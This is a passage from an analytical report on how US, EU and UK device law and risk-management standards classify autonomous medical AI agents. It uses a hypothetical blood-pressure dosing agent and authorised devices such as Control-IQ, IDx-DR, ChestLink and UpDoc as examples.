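Who uses a product may also affect its risk class. The FDA asks about functions for patients and about generalists using tools in a specialist's field. A family doctor may miss an error in a cardiology recommendation that a cardiologist would notice. Hall Render points out that even specialists may be unable to check some measurements and laboratory results.

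The FDA also wants to count both missed cases and false alarms when software decides whether a patient needs more urgent care. If the example agent ignores a report of chest pain, treatment comes too late. If it sends every dizzy patient to hospital, it causes anxiety and unnecessary tests, and patients may stop trusting its warnings. An agent can therefore be unsafe even if it refers every difficult case to a person.

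Agents pose an additional problem because the grid ranks functions one at a time, while an agent's early mistakes can affect later steps. For example, a mix-up in ordering a routine kidney test can lead to a wrong dose, even though the order itself seems fairly harmless. A maker who ranked the test-ordering function by itself would underestimate the consequences. The FDA asks how chains of related actions should affect its requirements, but has not proposed a way to rank a chain.

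#### What autonomy adds to risk

Lenz compares the two axes to the risk management standard ISO 14971, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. As a system becomes more autonomous, oversight falls and a wrong output becomes more likely to cause harm.

The comparison is useful, but autonomy affects only part of that probability. Harm also depends on how often the software is wrong. In simplified form, the share of decisions that reach a patient with an error is

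error rate × share of errors that nobody catches.

Suppose one system gives a clinician 1,000 dose recommendations, 20 of which are wrong, and the clinician catches half of the errors, so 10 reach patients. A more accurate system that acts alone makes five errors in 1,000 decisions, and all five reach patients. The second system is further along the FDA's axis, even though fewer of its errors reach patients.

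These numbers are invented, but the case is realistic enough to be an argument against using the grid as the final judgment of a device's safety. It is a weaker argument against using the grid to decide how much evidence a device needs. Before testing, nobody knows whether the autonomous system makes five errors or fifty, and nobody will be there to catch them, so it makes sense to require stronger proof of a low error rate from its maker.

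### Disputes over the FDA grid

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers and foundation model developers, supports the two axes in principle but argues that neither device makers nor FDA reviewers have a consistent way to place a product on them. It wants objective criteria and worked examples from different areas of medicine.

The FDA treats directiveness as a continuum because a maker can reword an instruction without changing its effect. The Chamber agrees that adding a disclaimer does not change the effect either. Its request for examples is still reasonable, because two companies selling almost identical dosing agents should not have to guess whether reviewers will consider "your next step is 10 milligrams" information or an instruction.

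The Chamber also fears sudden jumps in regulatory burden, which would encourage companies to design products around the boundaries instead of the risks. This objection is hard to reconcile with its request for clear criteria, because clear boundaries create such jumps. Evidence requirements could increase gradually along the grid, but a device's legal class would still jump from Class II to Class III.

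Covington finds it unclear how positions on the grid correspond to the three American device classes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that the grid should guide risk management and evidence but should not automatically set a device's class. In its view, statute and established procedures determine the class and the route to market.

The Chamber is right about current US law, which has no rule that autonomous software belongs in a higher class. A device generally takes the class of the legally marketed type to which it is equivalent. A device with no equivalent starts in Class III, unless the FDA accepts a request to put it in a lower class. Autonomy can still affect a device's class, because a maker cannot claim equivalence if new technology raises different questions of safety and effectiveness.

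The sharpest disagreement is over whether a tool should be in a higher risk class just because a patient uses it. The Chamber argues that it should not. Information to discuss at a future appointment carries less risk than a recommendation to change a drug immediately, and a qualified reviewer may check the output before anyone acts on it.

This is a good argument about the appointment tool, but the FDA's grid can already rank that tool lower as less directive. The argument is much weaker for the example agent. When the agent tells a patient to double a dose, only the patient could catch a mistake, and most patients do not know the maximum dose. Innolitics reports that under the FDA's proposal, patient use may move a function up the consequences axis, but a patient's inability to check an output makes harm more likely, not more severe. A third factor for the user's ability to detect errors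 would be clearer.

Some lawyers also doubt that the FDA's authority extends to devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. The FDA has not yet issued a revised grid in response to the comments.

### High-risk status under the EU AI Act

The AI Act adds a separate classification in Europe. It has four levels, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device needs assessment by a notified body.

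The Act's definition of an AI system refers to "varying levels of autonomy", but autonomy does not directly affect whether a medical device is high-risk. Both versions of the example agent are high-risk because both are at least in Class IIa. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, expects the vast majority of AI-enabled devices to be high-risk, with some Class I products as the exception.

The Act's high-risk duties were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. On 7 May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone these duties to 2 August 2028 as part of the digital omnibus package. Parliament gave its final approval in June, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The package removed overlapping rules for machinery but not for medical devices.

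Device makers got some relief. Taylor Wessing explains that the Commission may limit particular AI Act requirements where device law already imposes equivalent ones. Negotiators also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so an AI feature that only adds convenience no longer makes a device high-risk unless its failure would endanger health or safety. An agent's appointment-booking feature might benefit from the narrower definition, but its dosing function would not.

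Once the duties apply, the makers of the example agent and of an advising product in Class IIa will have to meet the same requirements, including those for data, documentation, logging and human oversight. The Act therefore separates Class I software from nearly everything else, but treats advice and autonomous treatment the same.

### The proposed revision of device law

In December 2025, the Commission proposed revisions to the Medical Device Regulation and the separate regulation for laboratory tests, giving the device industry another chance to change this arrangement. Device law would become the main framework for medical AI, and the AI Act would apply only to a limited extent. Notified bodies would handle AI-specific requirements during the ordinary device assessment.

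The Commission also proposed loosening Rule 11 so that more low-risk software could remain in Class I. If a product moves to Class I, its maker may no longer need a notified body, and the product may therefore cease to be high-risk AI under the current AI Act. The proposal would make little difference to the example agent, because a dose error can cause serious harm.

Parliament's public health committee approved its version of the revisions in 2026. It kept most of the Commission's proposal but added some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The vote does not change the law, because the full Parliament and the member states' governments must also agree on a text. Companies preparing for August 2028 cannot assume that the AI Act's duties will disappear.

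### Self-declared software in Britain

Great Britain's device classes come from the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which follow EU directives from the 1990s. The regulations have no equivalent of Rule 11, so much standalone software falls into Class I. Makers of Class I software declare that it meets the requirements and register it with the MHRA, and no independent organisation examines the file first.

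The example agent could be in Class I or IIa. Class IIa would apply if authorities regarded its use of blood-pressure readings as monitoring a vital physiological process. That does not depend on who decides the dose, so the two versions would probably be in the same class.

Self-declaration is defensible for simple software whose mistakes are easy to notice. It is a poor fit for an agent that changes prescriptions, because the agent might be sold without an outside assessment and then change doses without a clinician checking each one for errors. The company may still test it carefully, and a hospital may demand to see that testing, but the risk class would not require an independent check. In the EU, a notified body would have to assess the same product.

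The UK government said in 2022 that it intended to bring software classification closer to the IMDRF's scheme, and the MHRA plans to consult on classification. Adopting the IMDRF's scheme would put the autonomous version in Category III and make self-declaration hard to justify. But the UK would also be adopting the scheme's weakness on autonomy. The National Commission has proposed tiers for agents based on how much they do independently, which is one way to address that weakness.

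### The example agent in each scheme

The table shows where both versions fall in each scheme, based only on their dosing function. Most entries are inferences because the product is hypothetical and no authority has classified it.

| Scheme | Advising version | Autonomous version | Effect of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDRF grid | Category II | Category III | Indirect |
| EU Rule 11 | Class IIa or IIb | Class IIb, possibly III | None in the rule, some in the guidance |
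| EU Rule 22 | Does not apply | Probably does not apply; Class III if it does | Decisive, but only for therapeutic devices |
| IEC TR 60601-4-1 | Machine monitors and suggests | At or near full autonomy | The only thing measured |
| FDA discussion paper | Directs action; moderate to severe consequences | Fully autonomous; moderate to severe consequences | One of two axes |
| US device classes | Possibly exempt; otherwise probably Class II | Probably Class II | Mainly affects whether it is a device |
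| EU AI Act | High-risk | High-risk | None directly |
| British device classes | Class I or IIa | Class I or IIa | Probably none |

In the United States, autonomy greatly affects whether the FDA reviews an agent but has little effect on its risk class. A version that only advises might not be regulated as a device if it meets the decision-support criteria, whereas an autonomous version needs FDA review. If the advising version fails those criteria, both versions probably end up in Class II.

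Some disagreements come from the schemes' different purposes. Legal classification has to sort thousands of products into a few groups, and a maker needs to know its product's group early enough to plan the application. Severity is convenient for this because the maker can estimate it from the intended purpose, whereas the degree of autonomy can depend on a setting that a hospital changes after purchase. If the practice switches the example agent from requiring approval to prescribing automatically, the severity of a wrong dose stays the same, but the chance of catching it falls.

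The schemes also rest on different assumptions about clinicians. Rule 11 treats the two versions alike, which is sensible if clinicians approve nearly every suggestion without checking, because their approval then removes little risk, but a serious mistake if they catch most of the errors. The FDA's activity axis, by contrast, rates a supervised product as lower risk before anyone has shown that the supervision works. A maker could therefore lower its product's apparent risk by adding an approval button that busy doctors press automatically.

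A better rule would base the class on the severity of a wrong action and raise it when nobody can reliably stop that action in time. To claim the lower class, the maker would have to show that clinicians catch errors under normal working conditions. For the example agent, the maker could insert known dosing mistakes into a simulated clinic and count how many the doctors reject. This test would cost more than declaring that a human is in charge, but the declaration alone is weak evidence for a lower class.

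## Autonomous devices that regulators have already authorised

Some devices already change a treatment or rule out a disease without a clinician approving the decision. Regulators authorised them under rules written for ordinary products. The makers obtained authorisation largely by choosing tasks small enough to test thoroughly and by limiting the harm a wrong decision could do.

### Insulin pumps that set their own dose

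People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin and have to take it for life. Too much can leave someone unconscious within hours, so a pump that sets doses automatically is delivering a dangerous drug without a person deciding how much.

Control-IQ, from the American company Tandem Diabetes Care, is software that runs on an insulin pump. It uses readings from a sensor under the skin to predict the patient's glucose level 30 minutes ahead. Every five minutes, it can raise, lower or suspend the background flow of insulin. It also gives a correction dose if it predicts that glucose will rise too high. Patients still have to deliver their own mealtime insulin, because the software cannot predict when they will eat.

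Before December 2019, the FDA had approved insulin dosing software only as part of complete, fixed systems in Class III, according to Healio's *FDA authorizes marketing of first interoperable insulin dosing controller* (2019). Tandem asked for a lower class for its controller through the De Novo route, which is open to new types of device. The FDA put this type of controller in Class II that December, five months after receiving the request. Makers of equivalent controllers can now use the 510(k) route. Insulet's Omnipod 5 algorithm received 510(k) clearance in December 2025, according to an Innolitics database.

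The pivotal trial involved 168 people aged 14 to 71 at seven American clinics. For six months, 112 of them used Control-IQ and 56 used a pump and sensor without automation. *New closed-loop insulin systems*, a review, reports that the share of time with glucose in the target range rose from 61% to 71% in the Control-IQ group and stayed at 59% in the control group. The ten-point increase equals almost two and a half hours a day. Nobody had severe low blood sugar. One Control-IQ user developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids caused by lack of insulin, after their insulin tubing failed, according to the trial summary from Innolitics.

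Participants had to show that they could use the equipment before the trial began, so less careful users might do worse. Later data are reassuring. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* covers more than 9,000 users, whose time in range also rose by over ten percentage points and stayed higher all year. But it leaves out anyone who gave up before the year ended. A meta-analysis of seven randomised trials, *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, found a similar gain in time in range but no significant reduction in low glucose during the day.

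### Conditions on the controller

A Class II device often has to meet "special controls", binding requirements for one type of device. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets them out for insulin controllers. These matter most for autonomy:

- The maker must provide clinical data from the kinds of patients and situations the device is meant for. The FDA can also require data collection after launch.
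- The controller may take glucose readings only from sensors, and command only pumps, that the FDA has cleared for this use, unless the agency accepts an alternative.
- Treatment must stay safe when the connection to the sensor or pump fails, and when incoming data fall outside the specified limits.
- The device must keep a log of its commands, faults, alarms and lost connections.
- The makers of the connected parts must agree who handles complaints and reports of harm.

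The FDA also ordered a post-market study of Control-IQ. When it extended the device's authorisation to children aged 6 to 13 in 2020, it required Tandem to add them to that study because of remaining uncertainties, according to Innolitics. The label includes a warning against use in children under six and in anyone who weighs less than 55 pounds or needs less than ten units of insulin a day.

The Omnipod 5 has a particularly clear fallback. If its controller gets no sensor data for 20 minutes, the patient receives no more than the pre-programmed background dose, according to Innolitics. Full automation resumes when a valid reading arrives. This works because the device can revert to ordinary pump treatment and because a machine can easily detect missing data.

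More general rules cover physiologic closed-loop control, the engineering term for what these pumps do. The international standard IEC 60601-1-10 requires makers of such controllers to describe how patients respond to the treatment, how much that response varies and what could disturb it. They must also design a fallback mode for when the loop can no longer work safely. The FDA's 2023 guidance on these devices adds advice on testing, including with computer models of patients. It also covers what happens when control returns to a clinician who has stopped paying attention.

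These rules suit a ventilator or an anaesthetic pump well. They depend on an engineer being able to describe mathematically how the input relates to the output, which isn't possible for a conversation with a patient.

### Eye screening without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina long before a patient notices, and many people with diabetes miss their yearly eye examination. IDx-DR, since renamed LumineticsCore, is meant to find this damage in a family doctor's practice. A staff member photographs both eyes, and the software analyses the photographs without a clinician having to read them. If it detects more than mild diabetic retinopathy, the patient should see an eye specialist. Otherwise, the patient should return in 12 months.

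The FDA authorised IDx-DR through the De Novo route in April 2018, and it too went into Class II. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company that developed the device, and colleagues published the pivotal trial that year. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, and the main analysis included 819 of them. A specialist reading centre determined who had diabetic retinopathy, using wider and more detailed images than the software received.

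The software detected more than mild retinopathy in 173 of the 198 people who had it, a sensitivity of 87%. It cleared 556 of the 621 people who did not, a specificity of 90%. Both figures exceeded the preset targets of 85% and 82.5%.

Missing 25 of 198 cases may be acceptable for this device, even with nobody checking its results, because the disease usually progresses slowly, a patient with a false negative should be screened again a year later, and many patients would probably not be examined at all without it. The same miss rate would be unacceptable in software that rules out a stroke.

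The special controls require clinical performance data, a training programme for operators and a study of whether operators can use the device properly. The authorised use excludes some patients, such as those already diagnosed with retinopathy. When photographs are too poor to analyse, the software gives no result on the disease. The operator then retakes them, and if they are still too poor, the patient goes to a specialist. About 96% of participants in the trial had usable images, so these referrals would not overload specialists.

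### Clearing patients in Europe

Two European products go a step further into specialists' work by taking healthy patients off their lists.

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, writes the final report on chest X-rays in which it finds no abnormality and leaves the rest to a radiologist. It received a CE mark as a Class IIb device in 2022. The EU requires makers to publish a summary of their clinical evidence only for Class III devices and implants, so outsiders have to rely largely on independent studies of ChestLink.

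The most informative of these studies is a retrospective one that Louis Plesner and colleagues published in *Radiology* in 2023. They ran ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals and compared its results with experienced radiologists' judgements. ChestLink flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays (99.1%). But it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones and would have left the other 309 for a radiologist.

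ChestLink's maker set the threshold so that the software reports an X-ray only when its confidence is very high, and leaves the rest to radiologists. It therefore spares them only about 8% of the X-rays in the study. The result looks slightly better when measured by sensitivity, the share of abnormal X-rays that the software catches, than it would to a patient given an all-clear. Of the 130 X-rays that ChestLink called normal, ten were abnormal, or about one in 13. Only one of the ten had a critical finding. The radiologists' original reports at the hospitals had missed far more abnormalities, although many of these were minor.

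Oxipit recommends introducing ChestLink in stages. A hospital first runs it on old X-rays, then has radiologists check its reports, and only afterwards lets it report alone. This makes sense because the share of normal X-rays differs widely between, for example, intensive care patients and patients referred by family doctors.

DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, assesses magnified photographs of suspicious skin lesions. Some NHS hospitals, including Chelsea and Westminster in London, have used it to discharge patients with harmless lesions without a dermatologist reviewing the images. In 2025, DERM received a Class III certificate in the EU, one class above ChestLink's, although both devices do much the same thing, which is to identify patients who have nothing wrong.

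In an early study, Michael Phillips and colleagues (2019) tested the algorithm on lesions from 514 patients at British hospitals. When they set it to catch every melanoma in the sample, it correctly cleared about 65% of the other lesions photographed with an iPhone. The study measured accuracy against biopsies but did not follow the patients whom the software had sent home, who are the people an autonomous system can harm.

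In 2025, NICE assessed such tools for patients urgently referred for suspected skin cancer. It accepted DERM for use in the NHS for three years while hospitals collect more evidence, and limited a competing product to research. One of its concerns was how few people with black or brown skin had taken part in the studies. The fallback for DERM is again a specialist, with a dermatologist taking over if the image is poor or if the software is not meant to assess that type of lesion or that part of the body.

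### UpDoc, an insulin adviser that talks

UpDoc, the type 2 diabetes software that works from a clinician's plan, is much closer to the example agent. The plan sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, missed injections and symptoms by voice, chat or keypad, and receives a new dose to inject. UpDoc is an autonomous system because no clinician approves the new dose before the patient receives it.

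The FDA (2025) cleared the device on 23 December 2025, 85 days after receiving the application, as equivalent to an older dose calculator called d-Nav. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists it as a "Calculator, Drug Dose". The regulation that covers it was written for lung function calculators. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) notes that this regulation is sparse, with no detailed list of special controls.

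UpDoc therefore has no pivotal study. The company submitted tests of the software, its cybersecurity and its usability, and the summary of its application states that "no clinical testing was performed". Control-IQ's maker had to run a six-month randomised trial. Some of this difference is reasonable, because UpDoc raises a dose every few days at most and a patient still has to inject it, while a pump acts within minutes. But most of it comes from the choice of comparison device. UpDoc was treated as equivalent to a calculator, so it had to meet the calculator's requirements, even though patients talk to it.

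*Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) reports a small trial of an earlier system from the same people. The trial randomly assigned 32 patients at Stanford to a talking insulin adviser on an Amazon smart speaker or to usual care. Over eight weeks, 13 of 16 patients with the adviser reached their glucose goal, compared with 4 of 16 in usual care. Patients using the adviser had 11 episodes of low blood sugar, none severe, and the software lowered the dose in response to each.

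The effect was probably large mainly because the adviser changed doses more often, an average of 7.3 times per patient compared with 1.6 for clinicians. The trial is weak evidence about UpDoc, mainly because it did not test a language model. Its software was "rules based and deterministic", so the same inputs always gave the same output. The trial was also tiny and excluded people who could not manage the technology at home. Nayak and Vakili later founded UpDoc, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device*.

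#### What the protocol decides

The FDA's documents divide UpDoc's central software into a Conversation Service, which talks to the patient and which the company calls the UpDoc Agent, and a Clinical Service. The dose comes "solely" from the protocol defined by the clinician. By default, a single adjustment cannot raise or lower the dose by more than 20%. The clinician sets how often the dose may rise, from every three days to every ten depending on the insulin. The dose can be reduced daily, but repeated reductions trigger a review by the clinician.

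The software has a separate rule for symptoms. If a patient reports a symptom listed in the protocol, the software may change the dose, or it may lock and tell the patient to seek medical attention. If the symptom isn't listed, the software always locks. This is a good fallback because it prevents the software from changing the dose in response to a symptom the protocol doesn't cover.

FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* also restricts later changes to the device. The plan approved with the device requires the company to keep the dosing logic deterministic and does not allow it to alter the core clinical decisions.

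Neither document mentions a language model. If one runs the Conversation Service, under these documents it could collect the patient's data and deliver the instructions, but not choose a dose. The company's summary states that UpDoc "does not interpret or diagnose symptoms" and only records whether they are present. That is true of the protocol, but probably not of a conversation. When a patient types "felt a bit wobbly before lunch", UpDoc has to interpret the message to decide whether it counts as a symptom of low blood sugar.

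#### Does UpDoc count as generative AI?

UpDoc (2026) announced the clearance in June. The company describes its product as the first cleared software device with patient-facing large language models. McGuireWoods attributes this description to the company alone. However, in a MedTech Dive article on the FDA's August discussion paper, a spokesperson for the US health department said the FDA had not authorised any generative AI-enabled device. The article adds that no device on the market uses generative AI "in a regulated way".

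Both statements can be true if the FDA looks only at the function it regulates. On this reading, the agency cleared a dose calculator that uses no generative AI, and the chat is a way of entering data, like a keypad. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* describes the same division, in which a language model handles the conversation and a locked algorithm calculates the dose.

Alternatively, the version the FDA reviewed may have had no language model. Speech recognition and fixed menus could do everything the public documents describe. According to trade reports from 2024, UpDoc used several models, including GPT-4, but those reports do not establish what was in the application a year and a half later. Innolitics also wondered in June whether UpDoc was announcing a second, newer clearance. This is unlikely, because a second clearance for an openly generative product would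 contradict the health department's later statement.

The first explanation is the most plausible, but it is awkward for the FDA because the Conversation Service is part of the device that the agency cleared. If a language model runs it, a device on the market contains generative AI, whatever the agency calls it. UpDoc is therefore good evidence that the FDA will clear a conversational device with a fixed protocol inside. However, the public documents give no error rate for the data that patients enter by voice or chat, so UpDoc is poor evidence that the agency has examined how well a language model handles the conversation.

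More products of this kind are arriving. In September 2026, the FDA cleared MODI, an app that adjusts injected insulin using a continuous glucose monitor (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Clears DreaMed MODI*). The same month, UpDoc (2026) announced that the US health research agency ARPA-H had chosen it to lead development of an autonomous clinical AI system.

### What made narrow autonomy approvable

The devices differ in technology, risk class and quality of evidence, but their designs have a lot in common.

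| Device | Task | What its decisions can be checked against | Most it can do alone | When it is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated insulin pumps | Keep glucose in a range | The next sensor readings | Change insulin within set limits | Return to a preset dose |
| IDx-DR | Detect one eye disease | Expert grading of better images | Send a patient away for 12 months | Repeat the photograph or refer |
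| ChestLink | Recognise normal chest X-rays | Experienced radiologists | Issue a normal report | Leave the X-ray to a radiologist |
| DERM | Sort suspicious skin lesions | Biopsy or a dermatologist | Discharge a patient | Send the case to a dermatologist |
| UpDoc | Adjust injected insulin | The protocol, then glucose readings | Change a dose, by 20% unless the clinician sets another limit | Lock and send the patient to a clinician |

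Each of these devices has a narrow task, so its inputs are similar enough for a trial of a few hundred people to cover most of them. IDx-DR, for example, receives only photographs of retinas taken with a specified camera.

Evaluators can also check these devices against a right answer, or at least a measured variable. Experts can disagree about a retinal image, but a reading centre can settle on a grade, and evaluators can then count the software's mistakes. The insulin devices do not need an expert's answer for each dose because glucose readings show fairly soon whether the dose was too high.

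Limits on what a device can do reduce the harm from a single error. The three imaging products can wrongly reassure someone, which can be serious, but none of them can start a treatment. The insulin products can, so they have dose limits. These limits protect less well against repeated errors. Four consecutive increases of 20% roughly double a dose (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07), which would take less than two weeks at three-day intervals. The maximum dose that the clinician sets in UpDoc therefore matters at least as much as the limit on each change.

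The fallback is the feature that most obviously replaces a supervising clinician. It needs a safe state to return to and a reliable way to detect when to return to it. A lost sensor signal or a blurred photograph is easy to detect. ChestLink's case is harder because the software has to assess its own confidence. The Danish study was useful because it measured how often that assessment was wrong.

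### What an AI agent lacks

The example agent looks promising at first because blood pressure is a measured variable and the protocol already limits each dose step and sets a maximum dose. Feedback is slower than with insulin, since a blood-pressure drug can take weeks to reach its full effect, but high blood pressure is rarely urgent, so the agent can wait.

Patients can write to it about anything, though, so its task is not narrow. Most of its messages have no single right answer to test against, and it cannot reliably detect its own uncertainty. When a language model misreads a message, it usually produces an entry that looks normal, rather than the gap that a broken sensor would leave.

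A fixed protocol around the model almost completely restores the limits on what it can do, provided that ordinary code enforces the protocol and the model has no other way to reach the prescribing software. Even if the model were badly wrong, or a patient talked it into something absurd, the dose would not exceed the maximum. The protocol also lets anyone work out what a dose should have been from the patient's readings, test results and symptoms.

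The code can also stop an early mistake by the model from leading to a wrong dose. If the code reads the date of the latest kidney result from the laboratory system and blocks any dose increase without a recent one, the model cannot raise the dose after mistaking an old result for a new one.

The protocol cannot check the facts it receives from the model. If a patient writes that she nearly fainted in the shower and the model records no dizziness, the protocol will correctly calculate a dose increase that she should not have. UpDoc's lock for unfamiliar symptoms has the same weakness, since the software can lock only if the conversation part passes the symptom on. Innolitics similarly argues that, with a fixed dosing engine, the main danger becomes the model extracting or routing the wrong facts rather than inventing a dose.

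Designers can narrow this gap. The agent can take readings directly from the cuff instead of the chat, ask the same short list of symptom questions before every dose change, and show patients what it has recorded so they can correct it. These steps turn much of the conversation back into a form, which is less pleasant to use but far easier to test.

The maker could test the remaining part too, in roughly the way IDx-DR was tested. Clinicians could label the symptoms in a large set of real patient messages, and the maker could count how many the model misses. If it missed none in 300 messages that each contained a warning symptom, the maker could be 95% confident that the true miss rate was below about 1%. This holds only if the messages resemble those future patients will write, and only for the version of the model tested. Control-IQ's trial didn't have this version problem because no outside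 supplier could replace the algorithm halfway through.

A protocol for doses also doesn't cover the agent's other messages. Suppose the patient asks whether he can take ibuprofen for his back. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, combined with some blood-pressure drugs, damage the kidneys, so a careless "yes" could do more harm than a slightly wrong dose. The maker could restrict the agent to approved answers and send every other question to the practice. The agent would then have all the features that made UpDoc approvable, but the practice would get many more messages.

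The case for the existing rules is therefore fairly strong for agents that a maker is willing to confine like this. It is much weaker for an agent that chooses its own treatment strategy or tools, because there is no protocol defining the right action. None of the authorised devices discussed here comes close to that level of autonomy.

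## How hazard analysis works and where agents strain it

The makers of the authorised devices chose their dose limits and fallbacks through hazard analysis. ISO 14971, the main standard for this work, leaves the maker to set the acceptable level of risk. According to ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), a guide to applying the standard to machine learning, top management must write the policy for judging which risks are acceptable, provide enough resources and assign competent staff.

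### ISO 14971 step by step

A risk has two parts, the probability of harm and its severity. To estimate them, the maker traces how an ordinary event could lead to an injury. A patient's husband who also has high blood pressure might, for instance, borrow the cuff that sends her readings to the example agent.

1. The maker describes the intended use and any misuse it can reasonably foresee. Couples share cuffs, so this misuse is foreseeable.
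2. It identifies the hazards, which are potential sources of harm. One is an excessive dose of a drug that lowers blood pressure.
3. It works out the sequence of events that could bring the hazard to a patient. The husband's readings enter his wife's record, the agent takes them for hers and raises her dose, and she collects the new tablets.
4. The result is a hazardous situation, in which the hazard can reach someone. The wife, whose blood pressure was fine, is now taking too much of the drug.
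5. This may lead to harm. She may faint and break a hip, or she may feel nothing at all.
6. The maker estimates the risk from the severity of the injury and two probabilities: that the hazardous situation arises, and that it then causes harm.
7. If the company's policy rules the risk unacceptable, the maker adds controls.
8. The maker judges the residual risk, which is whatever remains after the controls, and weighs the total for the whole device against the benefits. Once the device is on sale, it keeps checking these judgements against experience.

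The standard ranks risk controls, with safer design first, then protective measures, then warnings. A cuff that recognises its wearer would be a safer design. As a protective measure, the agent could hold the dose when readings jump suddenly and ask the patient to measure again. A warning in the instructions not to share the cuff is the weakest option. The maker also has to check that each control works and creates no new risk. For example, holding the dose after a sudden jump delays treatment for a patient whose blood pressure really has jumped.

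### What the companion standards add

IEC 62304 covers the life cycle of medical software, from planning to maintenance. It has three safety classes, A to C, based on the worst injury that a software failure could contribute to. To determine the class, the manufacturer must assume that the software will fail. According to the Johner Institute, a German consultancy, manufacturers tend to overlook that this assumption applies only to classification. If they also used it to estimate the risk of dosing software, they would have to treat every dose as wrong.

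Safeguards outside the software can lower its class, and a clinician's review may count as one. The autonomous version of the example agent has no such review, and a wrong dose can kill, so it probably belongs in Class C.

IEC 62304 dates from 2006, and its second edition is running late. According to the Johner Institute, the working group received almost 1,500 comments on a 2025 draft and was preparing another in July 2026. The institute expects publication in 2029. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) reported that an earlier draft merged Classes B and C into one level. The proposed scope in BSI's *Medical device software* includes AI software but excludes data quality and the validation of "emergent characteristics". The new edition would therefore cover the code that connects the example agent to the prescribing service, but not whether the language model understands what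 patients write.

IEC 62366-1 covers use errors, in which a person does something, or fails to do it, and gets a result the manufacturer did not intend. The manufacturer identifies the tasks where a mistake could cause harm and watches typical users attempt them. An autonomous agent has fewer users, but the patient is still one. A patient told to "take two tablets" may take two in addition to her usual one. The doctor who receives an occasional referral from the agent is another user, and may know little about what it has done over the past month.

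ISO 42001 sets requirements for how a company manages its AI work, including a policy, clear responsibilities and assessments of how AI systems affect people. Outside auditors can certify that a company meets them. General AI standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so losing a customer could count as a risk. ISO considers that definition useful for running a business but different from the one used in health care. A medical practice can therefore take an ISO 42001 certificate as evidence that an agent's maker is organised, but can learn very little from it about how often the agent gets a dose wrong.

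England also requires manufacturers of health IT to meet DCB0129, an NHS standard. The manufacturer must appoint a clinical safety officer and produce a risk management plan, a hazard log and a safety case report, which sets out the evidence and argument that the product is safe enough. Manufacturers that have completed ISO 14971 still have to do this, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service, an NHS advice site. The standard is valuable for agents because it covers health IT generally, so a scheduling agent that falls outside medical device law can still need a hazard log.

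Its legal force is less clear. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* calls compliance legally required, while its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes a duty on care bodies to "have regard to" the current versions. Changes to the law in 2025 and 2026 allow revised versions to bind both care bodies and IT suppliers. The review's 11 focus groups consistently found the current means of enforcing the standards insufficient. NHS England acknowledges that the standards do not adequately address AI. Its consultation on revising them closed on 11 September 2026.

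### Guidance on machine learning

In 2023, AAMI and BSI published a guide to using ISO 14971 for machine learning (TIR34971 at AAMI, BS/AAMI 34971 at BSI). According to AAMI (2023), the FDA had already recognised a 2022 predecessor. The guide keeps the ISO 14971 process and adds questions and examples about matters such as biased data, users who trust the software too much, and how much the device does on its own.

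BSI's *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023) warns that these systems can start harmful actions as well as recommend them, and that amplified errors could harm patients on a large scale. An annex on autonomous systems suggests how to adapt the IMDRF's risk categories to them.

ISO published a successor, ISO/TS 24971-2, in June 2026. In *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), NSF welcomes the specification's table of 15 hazards with possible controls, which is much fuller than the 2023 version. The specification also has a six-level autonomy scale that runs from manual support to full autonomy with continuous learning, so the top level combines two separate properties. The example agent acts alone but does not learn from its patients, so it would presumably rank below the top, although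 learning does not affect whether anyone checks a dose.

The new document has a larger gap. According to ISO, it "does not apply" to devices that use large language models or generative AI, which excludes the example agent and almost every other AI agent. The 2023 guide has no such exclusion in its scope, so an agent's maker may find it easier to justify, even though it is older.

NSF calls the exclusion "conceptually leaky" because language models fit the guidance's definition of machine learning. A maker that uses a language model only to sort messages into fixed categories, such as "dizzy" and "not dizzy", has to decide whether the guidance applies and defend that decision in its risk file. But the committee had a reason for the exclusion. NSF observes that the guidance assumes a limited set of outputs, a right answer to test against and inputs that vary little. Simply deleting the exclusion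 would leave makers of agents with advice that doesn't fit their products.

Other documents include IEC's *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* (2026), which covers data management, and IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), still a draft, which covers a device's life cycle through deployment and monitoring to retirement. Work on revising the general guide to ISO 14971 also began in July 2026, according to DIN's *Medical devices*.

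### One estimate for the example agent

Suppose the agent makes 40,000 dose decisions a year across all its patients. One in 2,000 is wrong, and 5% of wrong doses harm someone. The expected number of patients harmed each year is

40,000 × 1/2,000 × 0.05 = 1.

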